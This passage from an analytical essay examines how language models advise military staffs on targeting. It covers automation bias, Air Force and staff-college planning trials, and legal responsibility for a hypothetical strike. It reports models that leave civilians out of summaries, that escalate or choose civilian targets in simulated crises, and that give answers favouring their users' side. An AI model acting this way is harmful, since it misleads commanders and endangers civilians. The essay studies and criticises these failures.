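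Better tools could make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an improved model makes 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations rather than 50. If users stay as careful as the cadets, they will accept about one of those errors. If they come to trust the tool enough to accept 80 percent of them, as people did with Shaw and Nave's chatbot, they will accept 8, twice the 4 that the cadets would have accepted from the worse model. The better model is still worth having, but the command has to make sure its staff keep checking the advice.

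Sometimes officers don't check advice because they are following orders. Kahn and colleagues think early press reports that Israeli officers spent only seconds on each Lavender name were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If a procedure requires officers to rely too heavily on an algorithm, following it is not a psychological bias, and a course on automation bias would not change the procedure.

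### What reduces over-reliance

The clearest evidence for getting people to check advice comes from paying them for right answers and telling them immediately when they are wrong. Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, with immediate feedback. The share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected rose from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. They also accepted correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

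Targeting staff rarely get feedback on errors they miss. An error in a target file may be discovered months after the strike, if ever, and the person who approved the summary may never hear of it. Exercises are the obvious place to provide this feedback, since the organisers know which files contain mistakes.

Forming a view before seeing the advice takes little effort when the evidence is a picture. When the advice is a summary, users would have to read the reports first, so a command might require this only for questions such as whether civilians use the site. The evidence on timing is mixed. Physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that appeared early and without much help in interpreting them, but *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether it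 came as a first or a second opinion.

Explanations of AI advice have a poor record. In another randomised study that *AI Consilium* describes, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best designs make users verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) suggests prompting users to pause and showing them when the AI is uncertain. Both ideas are reasonable, but Shaw and Nave's experiments did not test them.

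Links to sources help an officer verify the claims in a summary, but they do not reveal omissions, which are the problem in the compound case. If a summary says that armed men use the courtyard, a link lets the officer confirm it in a few seconds. No link leads to the market, because the summary does not mention it. An officer who checked every link would find them all accurate and could become more confident in an incomplete file.

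All of the experiments that measured errors gave people a wrong answer to accept or reject. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not detect errors of omission, which are the most likely errors with summaries. A military staff could test for these without much trouble. They would give officers summaries of old target files, some with one important fact removed, along with the original reports and a realistic deadline, and then count how many officers opened the reports and found the missing fact.

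## How good is the military advice that language models give?

How carefully an officer needs to check a chatbot's advice depends on how often the advice is wrong and in what way. It may get facts wrong, propose a plan that doesn't work, or recommend something unlawful or reckless. Advice can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a plan to strike the walled compound on a market morning could describe the vehicles correctly and choose a suitable aircraft and bomb for them, but still kill many villagers in the courtyard.

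Most public evidence on the models' plans comes from the armed forces. Outside researchers have done more of the work on restraint, mainly with models that are now old.

### Invented and missing facts

A tester measures invention in a summary by checking each statement against the sources and reporting the share that they support. The tester measures omission by listing the important facts in the sources and counting how many appear in the summary. The two results can differ widely. Every sentence in the compound summary was true, so it would score 100 percent on the first measure. If each of the ten reports contained one important fact, it would score 90 percent on the second, even though it left out the only civilians in the reports.

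Someone also has to decide which facts are important, and that depends on what the summary is for. The market matters little to an analyst counting vehicles but a great deal to a lawyer. A good score on a general test of summarising is therefore weak evidence that a model can summarise target files well.

Several of the military trials below revealed omissions, though none measured omissions in summaries of intelligence reports. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, two students used AI agents for mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what its orders require and what stands in the way. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that the finished brief lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because the students' instructions to the agents had gaps.

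In the students' setup, the agent that compiled the brief received only what the other agents had written, not the original orders, so it could not restore anything they had dropped. A test of one model on one document would not reveal this problem.

The published military results contain less about models inventing facts. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs a series of Air Force planning trials, said his team saw no hallucinations in the third trial. The tools in that trial worked from about 20 pages of prepared material, which makes invention less likely. An officer who asks an office chatbot about a town may give it no material.

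### Average scores and worst answers

The best recent evidence on consistency comes from a test with no military content. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and related versions. They could solve every family when given several attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

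Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary work. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. The results are therefore more worrying for an analyst who shows a chatbot satellite images than for one who pastes in typed reports.

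Models with the same average accuracy can have very different patterns of error. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of questions correctly. It might have a 3 percent chance of failing on every question, in which case its chance of getting ten in a row right would be 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. Or it might always fail on the same three questions in every hundred.

If a model's errors occur at random, an officer can ask the same question three times and take the majority answer, which would cut the error rate from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent. This doesn't help when the model makes the same error every time, and the officer may take the agreement as confirmation. Leaving out a market could easily be an error of this kind, if the model treats civilian routine as background in reports about armed men.

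Averages also give little weight to rare cases. If 20 of 1,000 target files mention civilians, a model that misses the civilians every time but gets everything else right will score 98 percent. A commander needs to know the error rate on files that mention civilians, and testers can measure it only by including enough of them and scoring them separately.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The best-known comparisons of plans made by people and by machines are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Teams from industry and from one Air Force unit build software in about two weeks, and the Air Force compares its plans with those of serving military battle managers. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first trial, with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster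 than humans can* (2025).

The table combines information from that article, Henley's, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). "Course of action" is the military term for a candidate plan.

| Trial | Task | Speed of people | Speed with AI | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
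| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choose weapons for given targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people; one tool's recommendations 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write courses of action for varied problems | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% usable; people 48% |
| Multi-tool trial, May 2026 | Identify objects, choose a response and write courses of action | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figures; analysis still under way |

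Major General Robert Claude, who worked on DASH 2, told reporters that not all of the machine-made plans would have worked. The official claim that human and machine plans were equally accurate could still be true if many of the human plans would also have failed. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor in particular weather. These too were errors of omission, and spotting them takes more expertise than spotting an absurd suggestion.

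A large number of plans is also hard to check. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of each 300 would fail. A planner who spent 30 seconds on each plan would need two and a half hours to check the 300 for one problem, so in practice the software would also have to choose which few plans people read.

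DASH 3 produced the most striking result, with the AI tools scoring 97 percent and the human planners 48 percent. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution, most of them from Ohlund. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data, and they forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing.

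The winning company had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. A staff in a fast-moving war might not have time for that preparation. The 97 percent figure is also for the best tool, while the 48 percent figure is for the human participants in general. A fairer comparison would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

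The Air Force, which was promoting the project, also judged the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Ohlund said the tools considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. He did not mention harm to civilians, so a high score may not be evidence that a plan was lawful.

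DASH 3 probably did not test for the weather errors Claude had described either. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield.

Even with these caveats, the results are good evidence that software can help people plan under pressure when the material is unfamiliar. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because the companies built tools for one narrow job and the published accounts do not identify which tools used language models. The warning from Wood and colleagues against applying criticism of one type of military AI to another also holds for praise. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

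The May 2026 trial joined three of these steps, which is closer to real work but allows errors to accumulate. If each step were right 97 percent of the time and errors were independent, all three would be right about 91 percent of the time. The speed figure comes from one captain's description of his team's work. In a later sprint, the rules of engagement changed during the exercise, which could have shown whether the tools' output would stay within new limits on force. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or quality.

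### Results from staff colleges

Staff colleges have tested language models on work closer to what an officer might ask of a chatbot. In the Army's mission analysis experiment, 14 students used conventional methods while two others used agents running on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The larger group took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the larger group spent about 70 hours of labour and the pair spent four.

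The AI-assisted brief was rated "60% equivalent" to the human one, or 90 percent excluding the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, who wrote up the experiment, do not say who gave these scores. The scale also treats the human brief as perfect, so the scores cannot properly reflect where the AI-assisted brief was better. Weist and Kepley thought some of its text was better, especially the problem and mission statements. This is a good result for a first draft by two people in an afternoon, but the missing risk assessments are a serious gap in a document that a commander would use to plan an operation.

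In an Army War College game in July 2025, a team consulted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, through Donovan, a Scale AI product on a classified network. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the model proposed a plan that looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players noticed the flaw only after half an hour, and one still defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay."

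In another exercise that month, students had to recommend a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the software brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and two exercises are too few to show how often such failures happen. The resource error is still informative, because most planning staffs would consider checking resources a basic step.

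The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model tool in four planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. Chapa and Cantu (2025) found in *Human-Machine Planning* that students used it most in the early stages and when they were working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when he had to plan supplies. Experts often found its answers redundant. The college did not score the plans, so these findings are evidence only of where officers find the tool useful.

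### Restraint in simulated crises

A plan can be accurate and workable and still break the law or start a larger war. Researchers often study this risk by having language models play countries in a simulated crisis. Each model receives a description of its country, its goals and the current situation, then picks actions from a fixed list that runs from negotiation to attack. A program works out the consequences and reports the new situation to every country. After a set number of simulated days, the researchers score the actions.

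The first well-known study of this kind, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each played eight countries over 14 days, and every model escalated to some degree. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback escalated the most. In another early study, Jensen and colleagues asked models for decisions in 400 scenarios and found that they were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain.

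*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) studied the choice of targets rather than escalation. Drinkall ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, set in three regions of the world. He counted attacks on civilian objects and on "dual-use" objects, which serve both civilian and military purposes, and scored each model's tolerance for civilian harm.

All three models attacked civilian objects, which violates the principle of distinction, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini chose 0.90, so an armed force's choice between these models would have affected how much civilian harm its software's decisions tended to involve. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a short test might have made the models look more restrained than they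 were.

The test covers only part of the legal problem, which is whether a model will choose a civilian target when given a description of the options. A model could pass easily and still rank the Minab school high on a target list, because the school's database entry was wrong.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that users can control much of the danger with simple changes. They repeated part of the Rivera experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate readily. Action scores ranged from −2 for a peace initiative to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran ten simulations for each change.

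| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. Lowering it makes the model more predictable, which helps only if the model's usual choice is a good one. In effect, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model has an 80 percent chance of negotiating and a 20 percent chance of attacking at a temperature of 1, the chance of attacking falls to about 6 percent at a temperature of 0.5. If attacking is already the more likely choice, lowering the temperature makes it even more likely.

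The de-escalation prompt added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800. The countries took no nuclear actions across the ten simulations with the prompt, compared with roughly six without it. The crisis still worsened over the 14 days, and the average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the prompt.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support a narrower claim, that instructions matter a great deal. They tested one small model and did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything could have scored very well. If a 50-word prompt can more than halve escalation, a different one might increase it. A staff that wanted bold options could write such a prompt without meaning any harm.

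### Do games with nothing at stake matter?

Many officers would object that these games are weak evidence about advice to a trained staff. The models acted as national leaders, chose from a fixed list, and had no lawyer or commander to overrule them, and nobody would die if they chose badly. The cyberattack exercise at the Army War College gives this objection some support, since the students saw an aggressive recommendation and still ended up with a milder policy.

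A breach rate of 66.7 percent in a game does not mean that a chatbot would recommend an unlawful attack two-thirds of the time. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the results altogether, because armed forces want to use language models to run games like these. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operations plans and automatically wargame courses of action, initially for the US commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. If a model playing the enemy escalates too readily, the staff will get a false idea of how a real enemy might respond.

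The lack of stakes in a game matters less for a model than for a person. People may be reckless in a game because they know they will not have to live with the result, but a model does not have to live with the result of a real strike either. It receives and produces text in both cases, although a real target file will differ from the text of a game. The main difference is that staff can apply their own judgement in a real decision, and the value of that judgement depends on whether they check the model's advice.

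Comparisons between models are more useful than the absolute rates. Llama and Gemini played under the same rules, and Llama chose almost four times as many strikes on civilian targets. That difference would be a good reason to test Llama more thoroughly before using it in a headquarters, although it does not establish how either model would behave there.

### Telling users what they want to hear

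Elbaum and Panter's prompts steered the model towards answers its users would prefer, which in their experiment meant answers that favoured restraint. An officer who wants approval for a strike might steer a model towards giving it, perhaps without realising. Training on human ratings makes this more likely, because raters tend to reward agreement.

The closest military evidence comes from another experiment at the Army's staff college, described in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026). Officers used a language model as a wargame umpire to decide the outcome of each side's moves. Their first prompt described every friendly action in detail. The results consistently favoured friendly forces, and people often had to correct them. For the next plan, the officers ran two copies of the model, and the one given a short prompt with only the main effort and key tasks produced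 far more realistic results.

Weist and his co-authors think that the extra detail restricted the model's reasoning. A long account of one side's plan may instead have biased the model towards that side. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the evidence is thin because there were only two plans and no independent measure of realism. Either way, the finding fits poorly with the article's later claim that AI can play the enemy "without friendly bias".

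One episode shows how hard it is to tell a biased answer from a correct but surprising one. A friendly battalion of three companies attacked a defending force of more than five companies, and the model calculated that the battalion would keep 75 percent of its strength while the enemy fell to 40 percent. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for an explanation. The model's explanation was that the battalion had strong air and artillery support. When the staff reran the turn with weaker support, the battalion's remaining strength fell to as little as 55 percent.

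The rerun exposed an assumption the officers had made about the support, and it showed that the estimate changed in a sensible direction. The officers took this as proof that the original reasoning was sound, but a model that overrated friendly forces by the same amount every time would have passed the same check.

A more direct test would give a model the same ten reports on the compound several times and change only the opinion stated in the officer's request. One request could say that the staff believes the site is a command post, another could say that the staff doubts it, and a third could give no opinion. If the model mentioned the market only when the officer expressed doubt, it would be adjusting the facts to suit its user. In daily work, an officer can guard against this by keeping opinions out of the request or by asking separately for the best evidence against a strike.

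### How much newer models have changed

Most of these results come from models that are a generation or more out of date. The War College used GPT-4o, the Army's staff college used equivalents of GPT-4.1, and Drinkall's newest model was Gemini 2.5. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, which was small even at the time. Kelly and colleagues tested much newer models, but not on military questions.

Some of the older criticisms are now less convincing. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI cannot, by design, deal with problems that have no precedent. That is hard to reconcile with the example that opens Kelly and colleagues' paper, AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. Wilcox and Metcalf also found in 2025 that models could not calculate reliably, but newer models are much better at mathematics. A current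 model is probably less likely to propose a plan that exceeds the available resources, if someone has told it what they are.

There is less reason to assume that restraint has improved as quickly. Whether a model chooses a civilian target depends on its training and what the user asks, as well as its capability. The model without human-feedback training escalated most in the 2024 study, and a short prompt greatly changed Mistral's behaviour. A government version with fewer refusals could therefore be more or less restrained than the public version of the same model.

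The armed forces could test the quality of a model's military advice with fairly little effort. Drinkall designed his benchmark as a standard test for models before deployment, and he compared three models using 90 simulations. Elbaum and Panter ran about 1,300 automated queries at each temperature setting. Tests of that size could fit within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models, and the Pentagon could run them on the exact version it intends to install.

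## Who is responsible when advice contributes to a death

Suppose the strike on the walled compound falls on a market morning and kills thirty villagers. Investigators find the seventh report, which described the market, and the chatbot's summary, which omitted the market. Suppose also that the officer who asked for the summary sent it to an analyst, who pasted it into the target file, and that a commander approved the strike based on that file. One company had developed the model, and another, the integrator, had built it into the staff's targeting software.

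Several people and organizations may contribute to a death without any of them committing a crime. Criminal law depends mainly on what a person knew or intended, while military discipline can also punish neglect. A state can owe reparation for breaking a rule even if none of its officers is guilty of anything, and a company can owe damages for a defective product.

### The officer and the analyst

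The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not joined the treaty, but *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes purpose or knowledge as the typical standard for war crimes. For attacks on civilians, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Carelessness alone is not enough under either standard.

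If the officer never read the seventh report, they did not know about the market, and a prosecution would probably fail. If they read it, noticed that the summary left it out and sent the summary on anyway, they could be in serious legal trouble. The case is harder if the officer knows that the assistant often drops remarks about civilians but uses its summary without checking it because a deadline is near. That could amount to recklessness, depending on how well the officer understood the risk. Training that warns staff about omissions therefore makes it easier to prosecute those who ignore the warning, while staff whose command told them nothing have a better defence.

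Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects the law to shift from intent towards knowledge and risk, and from harmful acts towards failures to supervise. If software does more of the work and people mostly oversee it, poor oversight will be the most common human fault. As of May 2025, no one had prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so this remains a prediction.

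The case against the analyst is weaker. They received a clear summary from a colleague and, if nothing marked it as a chatbot's work, had little reason to doubt it. The case would be stronger if the summary had been labeled and a rule had required analysts to compare such summaries with the originals.

The officer and the analyst could still face military discipline. US military law punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect. After the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military disciplined sixteen people but concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The officer and the analyst could expect a similar outcome. But an armed force that has never told its staff how to check a chatbot's summary may struggle to show which duty they neglected.

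Any case against them would also have to connect the omission to the deaths. If the commander would have struck that morning even after reading about the market, the omission made no difference. But the commander would probably have waited until the afternoon.

### The commander

The commander can be legally responsible for their own decision to attack or for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes.

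The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. This test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. In 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. He was wrong, but the tribunal judged him on the situation as it had appeared to him.

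In the compound case, the commander's file recorded no civilians, and the strike was proportionate based on that file. The families would have to argue that reasonable use of the available information included asking for the ten reports. Commanders rely on their staff for almost everything, so the families would need to point to some sign that this file was less reliable than usual. One such sign would be a note that the section on civilians came from an unchecked AI summary. Another would be the commander's own decision to demand so many targets that nobody had time to open the original reports.

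Scharf and Bazzy illustrate the problem with an Israeli strike in late 2023 that killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, and more than 125 civilians. An experimental AI tool had estimated his location from intercepted calls. Scharf and Bazzy write that reliance on the tool complicates accountability, but they also report that people in the military had warned that the strike would destroy several apartment buildings. A court could therefore ask the ordinary question of whether the commanders accepted excessive harm. Responsibility is harder to assign in the compound case because the advice removed the warning.

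The second route is command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to meet than intent. Scharf and Bazzy add that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them and may not rely unreasonably on subordinates' assurances.

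Command responsibility would help the families only if a subordinate had committed a crime. If the officer and the analyst made an honest mistake, they committed no war crime, and the commander cannot be responsible for failing to prevent one. Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", which commanders must train, test and monitor as they would people. These duties are sensible, but the proposal does not supply the missing crime, because Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent and the digital subordinate therefore cannot have committed one either. A legislature could close this gap by making it an offence to use an untested system negligently in an attack. A court that did so by analogy would be creating a new crime and applying it retroactively.

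Scharf and Bazzy would also extend the idea of command to programmers, procurement officers and developers. But command responsibility requires effective control, the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or reach its own model on military systems, so it had much less control over what happened there than a field commander has over a platoon.

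### The state

A state is responsible in international law when conduct attributable to it breaks one of its obligations. Attribution is easy in the compound case because, since the Hague Convention of 1907, states have been responsible for all acts of the members of their armed forces during a war, including acts that exceed orders. An officer who broke the rules by using a private chatbot account to prepare a target file would still be acting for the state.

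The families would then have to show a breach. They would not need to prove a guilty mind, but an error is not automatically a breach, because the duty to verify targets requires only what is feasible. Their best argument is that the state had the information its commander lacked. Its forces had collected the seventh report, and one of its officers had the text at hand. Reading ten reports before attacking a fixed building was plainly feasible. The state could answer that the law judges the people who plan or decide on an attack by what each of them knew, but that answer is weak here because the officer who prepared the file was helping to plan the attack.

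A war-crimes conviction over the Minab strike would require proof about particular people, several of whom may have honestly believed the database was correct. A claim against the United States could instead rest on the fact that one of its analysts noticed the change to the building in 2019 but its procedures did not pass this on.

The legal remedies are much weaker than the principle of state responsibility. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and foreign victims generally cannot sue a state in their own countries' courts over what its armed forces did in a war. American courts offer them little more recourse. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government over many kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from combatant activities in wartime or from events in a foreign country. The Pentagon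 can make voluntary payments to families without admitting liability.

If the strike broke no rule, international law does not oblige the state to compensate the families, however many people died. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Bo quotes, writes that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap". This gap existed before AI and remains whether or not AI is used.

### The integrator and the developer

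The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, so prosecutors would have to show that an executive or engineer was an accomplice. In 1946, a British military court convicted two managers of a firm that had supplied Zyklon B to the SS. The product was a pesticide with legitimate uses, but the court found that the managers knew the SS was using it to kill people. Selling a general-purpose product is therefore no defence for someone who knows that the buyer is committing crimes with it. An AI executive who knows that a customer uses a model in targeting does not thereby know of a crime, because targeting is lawful in itself. Nor can anyone be convicted as an accomplice, or as a negligent commander, unless someone else committed the crime.

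Scharf and Bazzy would extend accomplice liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. Read literally, this would cover anyone who used a system with a known error rate, even one that erred less often than people do. Liability would make more sense for someone who kept a tool in service after tests had shown that it regularly failed to identify civilians.

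Foreign victims could once also sue a company in American courts for aiding a government's abuses. The Supreme Court largely ended that option in June 2026, in a case brought by practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement, who alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and arrest them. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) summarises the ruling as barring courts from creating new rights to sue over breaches of international norms, which leaves no liability for aiding and abetting such breaches. A separate statute, on torture and unlawful killing, does not cover aiding and abetting either, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026).

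Ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product remain. A product can be defective because a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, or because the maker did not warn users of a danger it knew about. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but the European Union's revised product liability directive explicitly covers it. The families would also need to show more than one bad summary, since all models make errors. They would have a much stronger claim if the model had a known tendency to leave civilians out of its summaries of military reports, and the developer could have reduced that tendency or warned about it.

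A company might reply that the customer had misused its product. That argument is harder for Anthropic to make because Amodei said that any use of Claude at Minab would have been within the company's terms, and a maker can hardly claim that it could not foresee a use it permits.

**The government-contractor defence** comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court decided that a supplier of military equipment is protected from such a claim if three conditions hold:

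1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the defence in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A Taliban operative who worked for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had built a bomb with tools he checked out there, and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured while confronting him, sued the contractor for negligent supervision. A lower court had blocked the suit because it arose from combat. The justices disagreed by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. They also repeated that contractors generally have no protection when they supply a "stock model", or when the government's specifications did not cover the alleged defect. They borrowed an example from *Boyle*: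 if the government orders an air conditioner of a certain cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature that the contract did not cover.

A general-purpose assistant closely resembles a stock model. If the Pentagon ordered a tool that summarises documents and did not specify what a summary must keep, the developer would have trouble arguing that the government had directed it to omit a market. It would have a stronger argument if the department had asked for a version that refused fewer requests and the families complained about the missing refusals. Palantir, the integrator, probably has a better defence, at least after Minab, because the military worked with it on the later changes to Maven and may have approved some of them in detail. The third condition gives both companies a reason to put their doubts in writing. A developer that had not validated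 its model for compiling target lists would have a stronger defence if it had formally told the department so.

Suing over a strike is still hard after *Hencely*. The Court accepted that state law may have to yield where the conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own decision, and choosing a target is a clear example. The company would argue that the commander's approval caused the deaths, not its software. Courts may also refuse to review the decision. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit over a US cruise missile strike that destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, because it considered the choice of target a political question.

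Plaintiffs would also have trouble getting evidence. Hencely had an Army investigation that named the contractor as primarily responsible, whereas the public has not seen the report on Minab. According to the law firm Freshfields, the dissenting justices in *Hencely* warned that such suits could require classified documents and the cross-examination of commanders. American soldiers hit by friendly fire after bad advice might have the best chance. They could sue at home under state law, and they would be more likely than foreign villagers to learn which software the staff had used.

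### The accountability-gap argument

Philosophers described a similar problem long before chatbots. Andreas Matthias called it the "responsibility gap" in 2004, in an argument about machines that continue to learn while in use:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning.
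3. So neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fairly be responsible for what it does.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to autonomous weapons and asked who would be responsible if one committed what would normally be a war crime. He ruled out the designers and the commanding officer for reasons similar to Matthias's, and the machine because nobody can meaningfully punish it. He also took from the ethics of war the premise that it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in a just war. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

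Both arguments concern machines that act on their own. In the compound case, a person approved the strike and could have refused, so a human kept control over the killing. The second premise also fits poorly, because a model installed on a military system does not learn from use. It is still hard to predict which summary will omit something, but staff can foresee that some will, and people are often responsible for risks whose exact result they could not foresee. For example, an employer who relies on a translator known to skip lines cannot excuse an omission by saying that they did not know which line would be skipped.

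The strict argument therefore fails when a human approves every strike, provided that the approval involves real judgement. Dorsey and Bo dispute whether it does in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, using press reports on Israel's systems in Gaza as a case study. They argue that software now does so much of the work of identifying, selecting and nominating targets that it can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement, and they reject the assumption that such tools merely augment human decisions. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini similarly argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that people keep formal authority, but that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque software together leave them with a marginal role in the decision.

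If officers have seconds to approve a target, it would be unfair to treat them as having made a considered choice. That is mostly a reason to look for responsibility higher in the hierarchy, among the people who decided how many targets to process, how many staff to assign and whether to test the tool. Those people usually had more time to think than the officers did.

Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar to whom Bo replies, objects that war without AI already has an accountability gap, because a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime. He thinks AI is a concern only if it widens the gap. He is right that AI did not create the problem, and the Kunduz case is an example of it. Bo answers that an existing gap is a reason to change the law rather than accept more of the same, and that nobody can compare the gaps with and without AI, because armed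 forces do not have proper statistics on human targeting errors.

Bo also discusses how errors combine. In a passage Bo quotes, Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan describe strikes without AI after which the people who prepared the target blame the commander's demands and the commander blames their intelligence. A chatbot gives them one more thing to blame. In the compound case, nobody opened the seventh report. The officer may have assumed that the analyst would check the summary against the reports, the analyst that the officer already had, and the commander that both of them had. Each assumption is reasonable on its own.

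Santoni de Sio (2021) divides the responsibility gap into several problems, which helps explain why people disagree about whether it exists. There may be nobody who deserves punishment, nobody who can explain why they acted as they did, nobody who can give the public an account of what happened, or nobody who regarded preventing the harm as their job. The compound case may involve all of these problems, but they need different remedies. Prosecuting the officer would not make preventing the harm anyone's job, whereas a rule naming the person who must read the original reports would.

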